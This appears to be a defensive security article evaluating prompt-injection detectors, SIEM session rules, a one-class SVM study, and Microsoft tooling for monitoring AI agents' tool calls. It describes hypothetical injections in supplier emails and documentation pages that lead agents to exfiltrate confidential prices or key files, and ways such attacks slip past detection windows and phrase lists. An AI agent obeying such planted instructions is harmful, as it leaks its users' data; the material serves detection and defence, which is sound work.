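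Precision is the most misleading figure because 11 out of every 12 test prompts were attacks. A tool that flagged everything would have reached an F1 score of 95.6%. LLM Guard's trained detector had a precision of 98.9%, but in a company log of 100,000 prompts containing 100 attacks, it would catch nearly all the attacks and also flag about 12,700 harmless prompts. Fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real. Vigil raised no false alarms on 1,000 harmless prompts, but its actual false-alarm rate could still be 0.3%. At that rate, it would flag about 300 harmless prompts and 84 attacks in the same log.

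### Trained detectors on agents' tool results in 2026

Gakh and Bahsi tested only prompts that a user types. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, October 2026) tested 15 trained detectors on text that agents receive from tools, which is where indirect injection arrives. One of them was the Protect AI detector that LLM Guard and Vigil had used.

Liu needed tool results that were certain to be harmless. Two benchmarks for agents, AgentDojo and τ-bench, supply the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. AgentDojo's tasks involve office work, travel, banking and chat, while τ-bench imitates customer service at a shop and an airline. Liu ran the calls without any AI model and recorded the results. Liu then planted attacks in the underlying data, such as in a calendar entry or product name, and ran the same calls again. Any result that changed contained an injection. A third benchmark,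 BIPIA, supplied emails, tables and programming answers with planted instructions.

The table shows six of the detectors, with false positive rates at their default thresholds. For recall, Liu adjusted each threshold until the detector flagged 1% of harmless texts, so the recall figures can be compared fairly.

| Detector | False positives, AgentDojo | False positives, τ-bench | Recall, AgentDojo | Recall, τ-bench | Recall, BIPIA |
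|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI v2 | 30.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

In Gakh and Bahsi's test, with Vigil's threshold set high, Protect AI's detector caught 96.8% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1.4%. At nearly the same false positive rate, it caught only 0.5% of the injections in AgentDojo, where the text was a tool's output instead of a typed request. *When Benchmarks Lie* (February 2026) also found it weak on indirect injection, with a recall of 8% at a false positive rate of 4.2%. Deepset's detector caught 99.8% of attacks but flagged 82.4% of harmless texts.

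Tool results differ from the prose used to train some detectors, which can cause false alarms. Protect AI's detector flagged 1.2% of ordinary business emails but 30.1% of the harmless tool results in AgentDojo, which are mostly records, lists and confirmations. PIGuard gave its maximum score to a message confirming a password update.

Errors also add up over a task. If a detector flags a fraction *f* of harmless results, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a task with *n* results is

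*1 − (1 − f)ⁿ*

AgentDojo's tasks had about 3.5 results each, so by the formula, Protect AI's detector should disrupt about 71% of them. Liu measured 69.1%. Even at a false positive rate of 1%, an agent that reads 50 results per session would have at least one false alarm in about 40% of its sessions. A company that blocks flagged results would find this intolerable, but a SOC that only logs the verdicts could accept it, as long as it didn't turn each one into an alert.

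Rankings on one benchmark were hardly related to rankings on another. Liu compared them with Kendall's τ, a statistic that is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. For rankings by recall, τ was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, and only 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks. Rankings by false positive rate were more consistent, with a τ of 0.67 between the agent benchmarks, so a company can learn more from another company's false alarm rates than from its detection rates.

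Training data explains part of this. PIGuard's developers trained it on 1,116 complete BIPIA texts, so its 95.1% on BIPIA is much less impressive. Its training data also contained 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts. When the instructions appeared inside tool results, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks from its training data and 55.8% of the others. Training on an attack's exact words didn't help PIGuard detect them in an unfamiliar kind of text. Horizon-Labs trained its detector on the kind of text agents receive. That detector led both agent benchmarks, and Liu found no overlap between its training data and the benchmarks.

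Liu also asked two general-purpose models whether a tool result contained an attempt to make the assistant do something the user had not requested. The models caught 54% to 78% of the injections in the agent benchmarks at the 1% rate, fewer than the best trained detectors. Results depend heavily on how the question is worded. *When Benchmarks Lie* tested four wordings with one model, and recall ranged from 11% to 93%, while false positives rose from 1.4% to 18.9%.

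A company choosing a detector should therefore test it on its own agents' tool results, at a false positive rate its analysts can handle. Attackers who tailor their text to a published detector can defeat it, so Liu treats the measured recall as an upper bound.

### What a phrase list is still good for

The NCSC's David C is wary of any defence that blocks known bad phrases, because there are "infinite ways to rephrase an attack". A longer list doesn't solve this problem, since each new phrase catches only one more wording, and the more ordinary the phrase, the more harmless prompts it will match.

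His warning is mainly about blocking, though, and Splunk's search doesn't block anything. If it wrongly flags a question about commas, the employee still gets an answer and an analyst spends a minute checking the match. Missed attacks are more serious, because a manager who sees an empty results table may believe that nobody has attacked the company's models. An empty table means only that nobody used the listed phrases in the text that the query covers.

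The search does find careless attempts, and it takes very little effort to run. Many people who test a chatbot's limits will start with a phrase they have read online, and serious attackers may do the same. David C expects them to need several tries before an attack works, and the first may be crude enough to match. That match could lead the SOC to an account whose later attempts the search would miss.

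The analyst's review of a match matters more than the match itself. Suppose three prompts contain the same override phrase. In the first, an employee is writing a training course and asks Claude to explain the phrase. In the second, a customer tries it on the support chatbot, gets a refusal and goes back to asking about a delivery. In the third, the phrase is in a document that an agent retrieved, and the agent then tries to send a file to an unknown address. The query returns all three without distinguishing them, assuming the document was in a text block. The analyst can tell them apart by checking who wrote the phrase, what request followed it, and what the model did.

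Phrase searches work best after an incident, when the SOC knows the attacker's exact words. If an investigator finds a hidden instruction in a supplier's document, searching all stored prompts and tool results for that sentence can show which other agents received it. A long, unusual sentence rarely appears by chance, so almost every match is worth investigating.

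## A test of session rules and anomaly detection on 1,100 prompts

A phrase search checks only the wording of a request. A SIEM can also compare the request with others from the same conversation and record how the model responded, which may expose an attack whose wording looks ordinary. In May 2026 Alshammari and Alsaleh tested this by connecting a gateway for Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft language model, to Elastic's SIEM. Their complete system caught 81% of 900 malicious prompts, compared with 54% for a keyword filter alone, but it also flagged 22 of 200 harmless ones. According to the paper, a company with 10,000 requests a day should expect about 110 false alarms a month, but the 11% rate measured in the test would produce about 1,100 a day.

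### Four rules and a 60-second window

The gateway first searches each prompt for suspicious keywords. It then sends a record of the exchange to Elastic, where four detection rules examine the past 60 seconds. The last column of the table shows how many attacks each rule caught that the keyword filter had missed.

| Rule | When it matches | Attacks added |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated phrases | A session contains more than three phrases that tell the model to override its instructions | 28 |
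| Unusual refusals | A session's refusal rate is more than two standard deviations from normal | 41 |
| Token spike | The token count exceeds 1.5 times the recent median | 7 |
| Risky source | A high-risk source appears in more than two sessions | 5 |

The refusal rule added the most. If the model refuses 4% of requests in a typical session, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the rule matches any session above 10%, so two refusals in ten requests are enough. A user who triggers it may well be probing the model's limits, and a SOC would want to know while the user is still trying. But like any rule that relies on refusals, it misses attacks that work on the first try.

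*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) instead treats a falling refusal rate as a warning, because it may mean the user has found wording the model accepts. The paper also measures how far a conversation drifts from its original topic and how much sensitive information it has accumulated, neither of which has an equivalent in the four rules.

The token rule is easy to trigger by accident. If the recent median is 400 tokens, anything above 600 matches, so an employee who asks a few short questions and then pastes in a report will trigger it. The risky-source rule can miss attacks because it requires a source that is already linked to earlier attacks and appears in at least three sessions within a minute. A hidden instruction in one supplier's email, read by one employee's program, meets neither condition.

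### A boundary around harmless behaviour

All four rules describe attacks that somebody anticipated. The system's other detector, a one-class support vector machine (SVM), learns what harmless exchanges look like and flags any that differ too much from them. Alshammari and Alsaleh trained it on 1,200 harmless exchanges from the same gateway, so they needed no examples of attacks.

The SVM represents each exchange by seven numbers: the token count, the entropy of the answer, whether the model refused, the response time, the number of keyword matches, the score from any other detector, and a risk score that the paper does not define. It converts each number to standard deviations from the average, which makes seconds comparable with tokens. It then calculates how similar two exchanges *x* and *y* are:

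*K(x, y) = exp(−0.1 × d²)*

Here *d* is the distance between them. Identical exchanges have a similarity of 1. If two exchanges differ by three standard deviations in one feature and agree in the other six, their similarity is 0.41. A second difference of the same size lowers it to 0.17.

During training, the SVM gives a weight *α* to each harmless example, and many of these weights are zero. A new exchange *x* gets the score

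*f(x) = α₁K(x₁, x) + … + αₙK(xₙ, x) − ρ*

which is positive if *x* is close enough to the weighted examples and negative if it lies outside the learned region. A setting called *ν* limits the share of training examples that may fall outside. Alshammari and Alsaleh set it to 5%, or at most 60 of the 1,200. They then adjusted the alarm threshold on harmless data, aiming to keep the false positive rate at or below 15%.

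*Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026) uses a one-class SVM to look for tampered rules in a knowledge base and describes *ν* as a direct control on the maximum false positive rate. That holds only while new traffic resembles the training data. If a company trains the SVM on short customer questions and its lawyers then start pasting in contracts, the SVM may flag the contracts even though there is no attack.

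The SVM relied heavily on response time and entropy, which measures how varied a text is. If each symbol *i* makes up a share *pᵢ* of the text, the entropy in bits is

*H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ*

The entropy of a text is 0 if it repeats one symbol and high if it uses many symbols about equally often. Of the attacks that only the SVM caught, 74% had an answer entropy above 4.2 bits and a response time more than 1.8 standard deviations above average.

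Alshammari and Alsaleh conclude that attacks show up in how a model behaves, even when their wording seems normal, but the kind of output requested could also explain the results. Their malicious prompts came from a dataset designed to elicit attack code, and a long answer full of code takes longer to generate and uses a wider range of characters than a short prose reply. A harmless request for a program could look the same. The paper also doesn't specify whether it calculates entropy over characters or tokens. If it uses characters, ordinary English prose already comes close to 4.2 bits.

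### What each layer added

The test had three stages. Alshammari and Alsaleh ran the keyword filter alone, then added the four rules, then added the SVM.

| Stage | Attacks caught (of 900) | Recall | False alarms (of 200) | False positive rate | Precision in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | 486 | 54% | 6 | 3% | 98.8% |
| With the four rules | 567 | 63% | 14 | 7% | 97.6% |
| With the SVM | 729 | 81% | 22 | 11% | 97.1% |

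The SVM, which looks at one exchange at a time, accounts for 162 of the 243 additional attacks detected compared with the keyword filter. That is two-thirds of the gain, even though the paper makes a strong case for monitoring whole sessions.

Alshammari and Alsaleh never tested the keyword filter and the SVM without the rules, so a company can't tell from their results whether the rules are worth their extra false alarms. The SVM might have caught many of the rules' 81 attacks by itself, because its features include refusals, token counts and keyword matches, the same signals that three of the four rules use.

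False alarms rose from 6 to 14 to 22 as layers were added, although the paper also argues that layering suppresses false positives because analysts give priority to events that several layers flag. The reported recall counts an attack as caught if any layer flags it, and under that rule an extra layer can't reduce false alarms. Requiring two layers to agree would reduce them, but it would also miss more attacks, and the paper doesn't measure how many.

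The complete system took 2.3 seconds on average to raise an alert, compared with 4.1 seconds for the rules. But in the paper's discussion of workload, only events flagged by both a rule and the SVM go to an analyst immediately, and the rest wait for a daily review. No rule flagged the 162 attacks that the SVM added, so under this scheme an analyst would first see them the next morning.

The complete system's F1 score was 0.883. A program that flagged every prompt would have scored 0.900, because 82% of the test prompts were attacks.

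### From 200 harmless prompts to 10,000 requests a day

Alshammari and Alsaleh say that their mix of prompts doesn't represent production traffic and that precision would be different there. However, they make a mistake when estimating the workload. They multiply 10,000 requests a day by a false positive rate of 0.110 and get 110 false alarms a month, or 3.7 a day. The correct result is 1,100 false alarms a day, or 33,000 a month, which is 300 times the paper's figure.

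The paper estimates that analysts would spend 27.5 hours a month reviewing false alarms, at 15 minutes each, and calls this well worthwhile if it prevents a compromise costing $500,000 to $2 million. With the correct number of alarms, the reviews would take 275 hours a day. The company would need 34 analysts doing nothing else for eight hours every day. At $50 an hour, they would cost about $410,000 a month, close to the paper's lower estimate for the cost of a compromise.

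Precision depends on how many of the 10,000 requests are attacks, which the study doesn't measure. Suppose there are 10. Using the formula from the first section, the complete system's precision is

*(0.81 × 0.001) ÷ (0.81 × 0.001 + 0.11 × 0.999) = 0.0073*

or about 0.7%, compared with 97% in the test. The next table gives the same calculation for each stage. Its last column divides the false alarms that a stage adds by the attacks that it adds.

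| Stage | Attacks caught per day (of 10) | False alarms per day | Precision | Extra false alarms per extra attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | 5.4 | 300 | 1.8% | 56 |
| With the four rules | 6.3 | 699 | 0.9% | 444 |
| With the SVM | 8.1 | 1,099 | 0.7% | 222 |

The keyword filter finds more than half the attacks, with far fewer false alarms per attack than the other layers. The rules produce the most false alarms per additional attack, at 444. Ten attacks a day is only a guess, but even with 100 attacks among the 10,000 requests, precision would be about 7%.

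This problem long predates language models. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) considered a hypothetical small computer network that produced a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught 70% of intrusions at the same false positive rate, the share of real alarms would drop only to 58%. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate limits such a system's performance much more than the detection rate does.

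By the same arithmetic, the complete system's false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.08% for half of its alarms to be real. Alshammari and Alsaleh expect tuning to bring the rate down to between 5% and 7% within 30 days, but they give no data to support this. Even at 5%, with recall unchanged, 1.6% of its alarms would be real.

A test with 200 harmless prompts can't measure rates this low, because a single false alarm is already 0.5%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.08%, a tester would need roughly 3,700 harmless prompts in a row without a false alarm. The small sample also makes the 11% uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 16%, or 700 to 1,600 false alarms per 10,000 daily requests.

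### Attack success rates that match the miss rates

Alshammari and Alsaleh report that the system reduced the attack success rate from 46% to 37% and then to 19%. This sounds like a separate and more important result, because it suggests that the system prevented harm. They count an attack as successful if the model's answer substantially complies with the malicious request, and as failed if the model refuses. They say they judged the answers against set criteria.

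The keyword filter missed 414 of the 900 attacks (46%). The system missed 333 (37%) with the rules and 171 (19%) with the SVM. For the success rates to equal these miss rates in all three stages, each stage must have produced as many harmful answers as missed attacks. The simplest explanation is that every missed attack succeeded and every detected one failed.

That is hard to believe, because Alshammari and Alsaleh describe the monitoring as passive, meaning it observes the exchanges without changing the answers. If so, the same 900 prompts sent to the same model should produce about as many harmful answers with the SVM running as without it. The SVM also needs the entropy of the finished answer, so the model has already complied or refused by the time the SVM raises an alarm.

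The 46% also appears to count some refused attacks as successes, although the paper defines those as failures. It includes all 41 attacks that the refusal rule added, because they had got past the keyword filter. But the rule flagged them because the model was refusing unusually often in those sessions, so presumably the model refused at least some of the 41.

The success rate therefore appears to measure the same thing as the miss rate. It would be a separate measure if the gateway had withheld the answer to every flagged prompt and someone had counted the harmful answers among the rest. The paper also doesn't give the success rate with no detector, which would be a useful comparison because Phi-3 Mini refuses some harmful requests on its own. It acknowledges that nobody measured whether different reviewers would have agreed on which answers were harmful.

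### Single prompts turned into sessions

Testing a session rule requires prompts grouped into sessions, but both datasets that Alshammari and Alsaleh used consist of separate prompts, with no users, conversations or times of day. Somebody must have grouped the 1,100 prompts into sessions and decided how quickly to send them. Alshammari and Alsaleh don't explain how.

These choices could determine the result. If ten attacks are sent as one session in under a minute and the model refuses three, the session's refusal rate reaches 30%, and the refusal rule can flag the whole session, including the seven attacks that would have gone unnoticed separately. If the same ten attacks were scattered among a hundred harmless requests, three refusals would hardly change the rate. An attacker who waits two minutes between attempts would never have two in the same 60-second window.

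The repeated-phrase rule caught 28 attacks that the keyword filter had missed, although both look for suspicious wording. They may use different lists, or a match on some prompts in a session may also have counted as a detection of the others grouped with them.

Mishra and colleagues found an extreme case of this problem in CoSafe, another conversation dataset. Every gradual attack in it has three user messages and every comparison conversation has one, so a program that only counts messages can separate them perfectly. For their own test, they gave every conversation eight user messages and paired the attacks with harmless conversations on the same topics.

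Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, is more open about how the test sessions came about, and uses a more realistic supply of harmless ones. Corll's program gives each message a score between 0 and 1 for suspicious phrases. Averaging these scores over a conversation works badly, because a user who sends four messages that each score 0.5 gets an average of 0.5, no matter how persistent the attempt is. Corll instead starts with the highest score and adds to it:

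*risk = highest score + 0.45 × share of messages that match + bonuses*

The program adds bonuses for a mix of different attack phrases, rising scores and near-repeats of the same message. Four messages scoring 0.5 each now give a combined score of 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95, above the blocking threshold of 0.7. A single message at 0.3 among three clean ones gives about 0.41, which the program allows.

This formula reached 90.8% recall and a 1.2% false positive rate on 588 attack conversations and 10,066 harmless ones, 10,000 of which were real ChatGPT conversations. If 10 of 10,000 daily conversations were attacks, its precision would be about 7%, ten times that of Alshammari and Alsaleh's complete system under the same assumption, but analysts would still face about 120 false alarms a day.

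Corll's attack conversations are artificial too. All but nine combine phrases from a collection of single attack prompts, because Corll knew of no public dataset of prompt injections spread over several messages. As a result, many of the conversations have identical scores. When Corll raised the weight for persistence from 0.375 to 0.4, recall jumped from 77% to 90% because a large group of these attacks crossed the threshold together. Scores for real attacks would vary more. On two other datasets, where attackers use only innocent wording, the formula detected no attacks.

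Corll also labels a conversation as harmless if it contains only one injection phrase among ordinary messages. This avoids alarms over stray wording, but an indirect injection may succeed with a single document.

### Harmful questions are not injections

The 900 malicious prompts came from CySecBench, a public dataset. Alshammari and Alsaleh describe them as 180 prompts from each of five types: direct injections, indirect injections hidden in retrieved documents, encoded attacks, attempts to override the system's instructions, and role-play.

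*CySecBench* (Wahréus, Hussain and Papadimitratos, 2025) sorts its 12,662 prompts into ten topics, such as cloud attacks, malware and network attacks, none of which is a type of prompt injection. Most of the prompts ask how to carry out a cyberattack, so *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) reviews the dataset as one of 13 collections of malicious-code prompts. A model should refuse to help someone write malware, but a request for that help doesn't tell the model to disregard its developer and isn't hidden in someone else's document.

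Wahréus and colleagues left such tricks out of CySecBench on purpose. They wanted plain harmful requests so that other researchers could test ways of bypassing a model's safety rules on them, and they warn against using datasets that already contain such methods. To get 180 indirect injections out of CySecBench, Alshammari and Alsaleh would have had to write instructions into documents and have the gateway retrieve them. They don't describe this step or how they produced the other four types. If they skipped that step, the study may have measured how well the system spots questions about cyberattacks.

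A smaller problem is that some of the labels may also be wrong. Wahréus and colleagues checked 500 of their prompts by hand and found that 29 (5.8%) were harmless or made no sense. At the same rate, about 52 of the 900 prompts would be too, so some of the system's 171 misses may have been correct decisions.

The harmless prompts came from a different source, Stanford Alpaca, a general collection of instructions. This invites another error, in which a detector partly learns to recognize where its examples came from. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this with Android apps in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*. They trained malware detectors on harmless apps from Google's store and malicious apps from Chinese stores. When they took both kinds from Google's store instead, one detector's recall fell from 96% to 85% and another's from 88% to 73%. A link to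 Google's store had been one of the strongest signs of a harmless app.

*When Benchmarks Lie* reports the same effect for malicious prompts. A classifier could identify which of 18 datasets a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy. If a dataset contains only attacks, a detector can label its prompts correctly by recognising the dataset, but this doesn't work on prompts from other sources.

Alshammari and Alsaleh's SVM couldn't learn what CySecBench looks like, because its training data contained no attacks, but it could still benefit from differences between the sources. An AI model wrote the CySecBench prompts to a formula in which questions begin with "How", "What" or "Which" and commands begin with verbs such as "Implement" or "Create". If the answers to these prompts differ from everyday answers, for example in length or the amount of code, that would help the SVM flag them. Harmless questions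 in the same style, such as how to protect a server against the same attacks, would be a good control. Alshammari and Alsaleh say that their 200 harmless prompts include cybersecurity questions, but they don't report how many or how often the system flagged them.

### The attacks it missed

The study's breakdown of the attacks its keyword filter missed is hard to reconcile with its dataset. Of the 414 missed attacks, 68% used role-play or hypothetical situations, 21% were instructions in retrieved documents, and 11% used other techniques. But 68% of 414 is about 280, and the test contained only 180 role-play prompts, so at least 100 of those 280 must have come from prompts that the paper assigns to another type.

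Alshammari and Alsaleh reviewed 30 of the complete system's 171 misses and found two main patterns. Some attacks read like ordinary technical questions and produced answers of normal length at normal speed. Others produced unusually uniform answers, so their entropy stayed low. The SVM missed both kinds because it can only flag an exchange if at least one of the exchange's seven numbers is unusual.

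The paper's example of the first pattern is a request to explain how SQL injection works. Many security courses begin with that question, and it's debatable whether a system should flag it. The paper infers from the second pattern that attackers are studying its defences. But the dataset appeared more than a year before the paper, so its creators could not have written the prompts with this detector in mind.

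Alshammari and Alsaleh acknowledge that they did not test attackers who know the detector. They argue that such attackers would struggle without knowing the harmless training data and the exact threshold. Not knowing these may slow an attacker down, but an indirect injection that changes one account number in a summary could leave all seven numbers unchanged anyway.

### What a SOC can still use

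Alshammari and Alsaleh acknowledge several other limitations. They tested one small model and warn that larger models may differ in how often they refuse, how fast they answer and how varied their answers are, so every company would have to set its own thresholds. They consider 200 harmless prompts from one source too few to represent contracts, financial reports, program code and questions in other languages. They didn't run the competing tools in their comparison table on the same data, and they leave agents that use tools to future work. Such weaknesses are common in the field. Arp and colleagues examined 30 papers from leading security conferences and found at least three of ten typical errors in every one.

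The study does support the conclusion that a gateway can log refusals, response times and token counts as fields, and that a SIEM can run rules on them alongside its login rules. On this set of prompts, those fields helped find harmful requests that a keyword list had missed. Most of the fields are numbers, so a company could use them even where privacy rules prevent it from storing prompts.

The paper recommends starting in shadow mode, where the system monitors real traffic but blocks nothing. This would also give a company a far better estimate of its false positive rate than the 200 test prompts can, without anyone having to label prompts. If only 10 of 10,000 requests are attacks, nearly everything the system flags is a false alarm, so the share of a day's requests it flags is almost exactly the false positive rate.

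Training the SVM on the same traffic is riskier. The paper suggests using accumulated harmless exchanges, but a company that has never looked for injections can't be sure which exchanges were harmless. If the training data contains enough successful attacks of the same kind, the SVM will learn to treat them as normal.

Because precision is near 1%, an unusual exchange is better used as supporting evidence than as an alert. Elastic similarly recommends treating a deviation from the baseline as a possible sign of prompt injection, then looking for harmful effects in the company's other systems, because a successful injection often stays invisible until it triggers a malicious action.

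## Watching what AI agents do after reading untrusted text

To steal data, a hidden instruction has to make an agent do something, such as open a file or send a message. These actions are tool calls, and a company can log them even when the instruction reads like any other business email. *Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR* (Scalzi, 2026), a post from the security firm Compass Security, explains how to do this for agents on Microsoft's services. It covers Sentinel (the SIEM from the chatbot example) and Defender, which detects and blocks threats.

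### Which agents Microsoft can monitor

Scalzi lists several kinds of agent. Employees can build agents with little programming in Copilot Studio or in the agent builder of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. Programmers can use Foundry or a software kit for Agent 365, the service companies use to register and manage their agents. Defender can also monitor some coding and desktop agents on employees' computers.

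Each managed agent gets an Entra Agent ID, its own identity in the company's directory, with named owners, a sign-in log and a risk score. This solves part of the problem in the recruitment example, where the log showed only the recruiter's name. With separate identities, an analyst can tell what an employee did from what an agent did on the employee's behalf, though the identity doesn't show whose instructions the agent was following.

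Microsoft 365 Copilot itself isn't on Scalzi's list, because Microsoft operates it and the customer didn't build it. Its audit records go to Purview, Microsoft's compliance product, and a separate connector can copy them to Sentinel. Only a global or security administrator can turn on the connector, and Microsoft charges for the data.

The records therefore end up in several tables.

| Table | Contents |
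|---|---|
| UnifiedAgentObservability | Prompts, errors, and tool calls with their arguments and results |
| CloudAppEvents | Tool calls without arguments, and verdicts from Microsoft's injection filters |
| BehaviorInfo | Actions that Defender's real-time protection flagged or blocked |
| CopilotActivity | Use of Microsoft 365 Copilot |
| AgentsInfo | The company's agents, their owners and their tools |

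The first table is the best one for reconstructing an attack, according to Microsoft's guide to securing agents with Sentinel. It is also new, since Microsoft released the connector for agent data as a public preview in May 2026. CloudAppEvents holds less data. As of June 2026, Microsoft's list of its fields includes the agent, the tool's name, the start and end times and the conversation ID, but not the tool's arguments or results, so an analyst could find out that an agent sent an email but not who received it.

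Ready-made queries can hide this gap. In August 2026 Trent, who writes a newsletter on Microsoft security, published searches of CloudAppEvents that look for words such as "sendMail" in the gen_ai.tool.parameters field. Microsoft's list doesn't include that field, and it uses a different label for the tool's name than the searches do. If the list is right, these searches return nothing, and an analyst could take the empty table to mean that nothing is wrong. Another of Trent's queries matches tool calls to flagged behaviours over seven days by user account alone. An employee with three flagged behaviours and 200 tool calls would produce at least 600 rows, most of them pairs of unrelated events.

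### One injection as a log sequence

Suppose an employee asks an agent to summarise the morning's supplier emails. One of them contains a hidden request to look up next year's prices and forward them to an outside address. If the agent complies, the log might contain these records.

| Time | Operation | Tool | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00:00 | Agent starts | None | Employee asks for a summary |
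| 09:00:03 | Tool call | read_email | The sender is outside the company |
| 09:00:07 | Tool call | open_file | The price list has the label "Confidential" |
| 09:00:12 | Tool call | send_email | Nobody in the company has written to this address before |

An agent's actions are more telling in combination than individually. Each record can look ordinary on its own, since agents read outside emails and open confidential files all day, and companies write to new people. In *11th June 2025*, the programmer Willison (2025) uses the term "lethal trifecta" for a system that has access to private data, reads text from strangers and can send data out. A SIEM can look for conversations in which an agent used all three abilities.

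```
every 10 minutes, search the last 55 minutes of tool calls

READ = a call that returned text from outside the company
OPEN = a call that returned a file labelled "Confidential"
SEND = a call that sent data to an outside address
       that the company has not used in the past 90 days

return SEND if there is a READ and an OPEN such that
    all three have the same conversation ID
    READ and OPEN both finished before SEND started
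    READ and OPEN both finished within 30 minutes of SEND
```

The shared identifier is the conversation ID, which Microsoft calls the "primary join key" for an agent's run. A run without one doesn't appear in Defender's views of agent activity. Joining records by user instead would mix together everything the employee's agents did in the same half hour.

READ and OPEN can come in either order. An agent that opened the price list at the start of the conversation still has its contents when it reads the attacker's email, so the attacker doesn't need the agent to open the file again. But both steps have to finish before the agent emails the prices out, because it can't send prices it hasn't received.

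The 55 minutes come from adding three delays:

*search period = time between runs + time window + longest log delay*

If the rule runs every 10 minutes, uses a 30-minute window and receives logs up to 15 minutes late, it should search the last 55 minutes (10 + 30 + 15). If it searched only the last 30 minutes, the first step could fall outside the search before the record of the last step arrived. Successive searches overlap, so the rule should report each tool call only once.

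The agent's log lacks some of the facts the rule needs. The SIEM has to join the log to a list of the company's domains, the labels in its document system, and a history of the outside addresses the company has contacted. The history is the hardest to collect, because an address that is new to this agent may be one the sales team writes to every week.

In return, the rule doesn't depend on the instruction's wording. It would match the same theft if the instruction were in Finnish or in an image the agent could read.

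### Ordinary work with the same three steps

Legitimate work can meet every condition in the rule. For example, a new customer emails to ask for a quote, and a salesperson tells an agent to answer. The agent reads the email, opens the confidential price list and sends a price to an address the company has never used.

If a sales team sends 20 such quotes a day, the rule matches about 400 of them in a month of 20 working days. With one real theft in the same month, 1 match in 401 would be an attack, a precision of about 0.25%.

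Excluding replies to the email's sender would filter out the quotes, but also any theft in which the attacker has the data sent back to that address. The employee's request is a better clue, because an outgoing email is expected after "send this customer a quote" but not after "summarise my emails". An analyst can check this in seconds if the log includes the prompt, but a rule can't easily make the comparison.

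A rule for one agent can be much stricter. An agent that only summarises email has no reason to send any, so a single attempt to send should trigger an alert, even without the other two steps. The company could also follow the NCSC's advice on limiting privileges and remove the sending tool, which would probably prevent more thefts than the three-step rule detects. The three-step rule is more useful for agents that need to read, open and send.

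### Attacks that the rule misses

An attacker may evade the time window by waiting, because some agents keep notes between conversations. If the email makes an agent save an instruction on Monday and the agent acts on it on Thursday, the two events are days apart and have different conversation IDs. A longer window wouldn't help, because the join on conversation ID would still fail.

Conversation IDs can also change for innocent reasons. Microsoft tells developers whose agents don't organize work into conversations to generate a new ID for every run. If such an agent reads the mail in one run and sends messages in the next, the rule finds no match. A similar problem arises when one agent passes work to another. Microsoft's format requires the calling agent's ID in these cases, but according to the June 2026 field list, that ID isn't searchable in CloudAppEvents.

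The rule also fails to match when a step leaves no record. The employee might have pasted the price list into the conversation, so that no tool call opened it, or the agent might have sent the data with a tool that keeps no log. The SOC could remove the confidential file from the rule, but then every reply to a new contact would match.

The rule also misses thefts that send data to a familiar destination. SesameOp's operators received their results through OpenAI, and an agent could upload a file to a storage service the whole company uses. Attacks that send no data out leave even less evidence. When a hidden instruction changes the bank account number in a summary, the agent makes exactly the tool calls the employee wanted.

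### Checking a tool call before it runs

With the settings above, the rule can report a theft up to 25 minutes after the data has left. Defender can also inspect a tool call before the agent runs it, as Microsoft's *Protect your environment in real-time during agent runtime* describes for Copilot Studio. If Defender flags the prompt as suspicious, it blocks the call, notifies the user, and alerts the SOC. The alert requires a separate connector, without which Defender still blocks the call but the SOC isn't alerted.

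The default rule for agents in Agent 365 only audits suspicious actions, recording them but letting them finish. To block anything, an administrator has to create another rule. Scalzi suggests one that blocks every type of threat for all agents. Trent would keep the audit rule, block only the clearest threats at first and expand from there. Trent's approach seems safer for agents that do important work, since neither writer gives a false positive rate and wrong blocks would add up over a session, as false alarms did in Liu's test. The drawback is that real attacks succeed during the trial period.

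Audited and blocked actions go to the BehaviorInfo table. Microsoft stopped raising alerts for them on July 1, 2026, so a SOC that wants an alert when a theft is blocked now has to write its own detection rule. The same change disabled existing blocking rules in Agent 365 until administrators recreated them. It also required an Agent 365 licence for features that other Defender licences had covered. Miller (2026), in *AI Features Cut from Defender for Cloud to Enhance Agent 365*, notes that this raises costs.

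According to Trent, the checks cover only calls that pass through Work IQ, Microsoft's set of MCP servers for its office data, or through an MCP server that the company has registered with Agent 365. Calls by any other route go ahead unchecked.

It is also unclear how much Defender can detect from one call. Microsoft (2026) says the purpose is to evaluate whether individual actions fit the agent's intended use and the company's policy. In the price list example, each action fits on its own. Detecting that the last one doesn't belong would require considering the employee's request and the email.

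### Hooks in coding agents

Monitoring coding agents on employees' computers requires a different method, because the agents run with the employee's permissions and their activity doesn't pass through Microsoft's cloud. Some of these agents provide hooks, which are points where the agent pauses and sends information to another program. Microsoft uses hooks to inspect the user's prompt, each tool call before it runs, and each result before the agent continues.

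Microsoft gives the example of a coding agent that fetches a project's documentation. The page contains hidden instructions to read a file of passwords and keys and post it to an outside address. Defender finds the instructions in the tool's result and stops the agent before any data leaves. Because Defender is searching for injected text, it can fail in the same way as the trained detectors Liu tested on tool results. Microsoft's description includes no recall or false positive rate.

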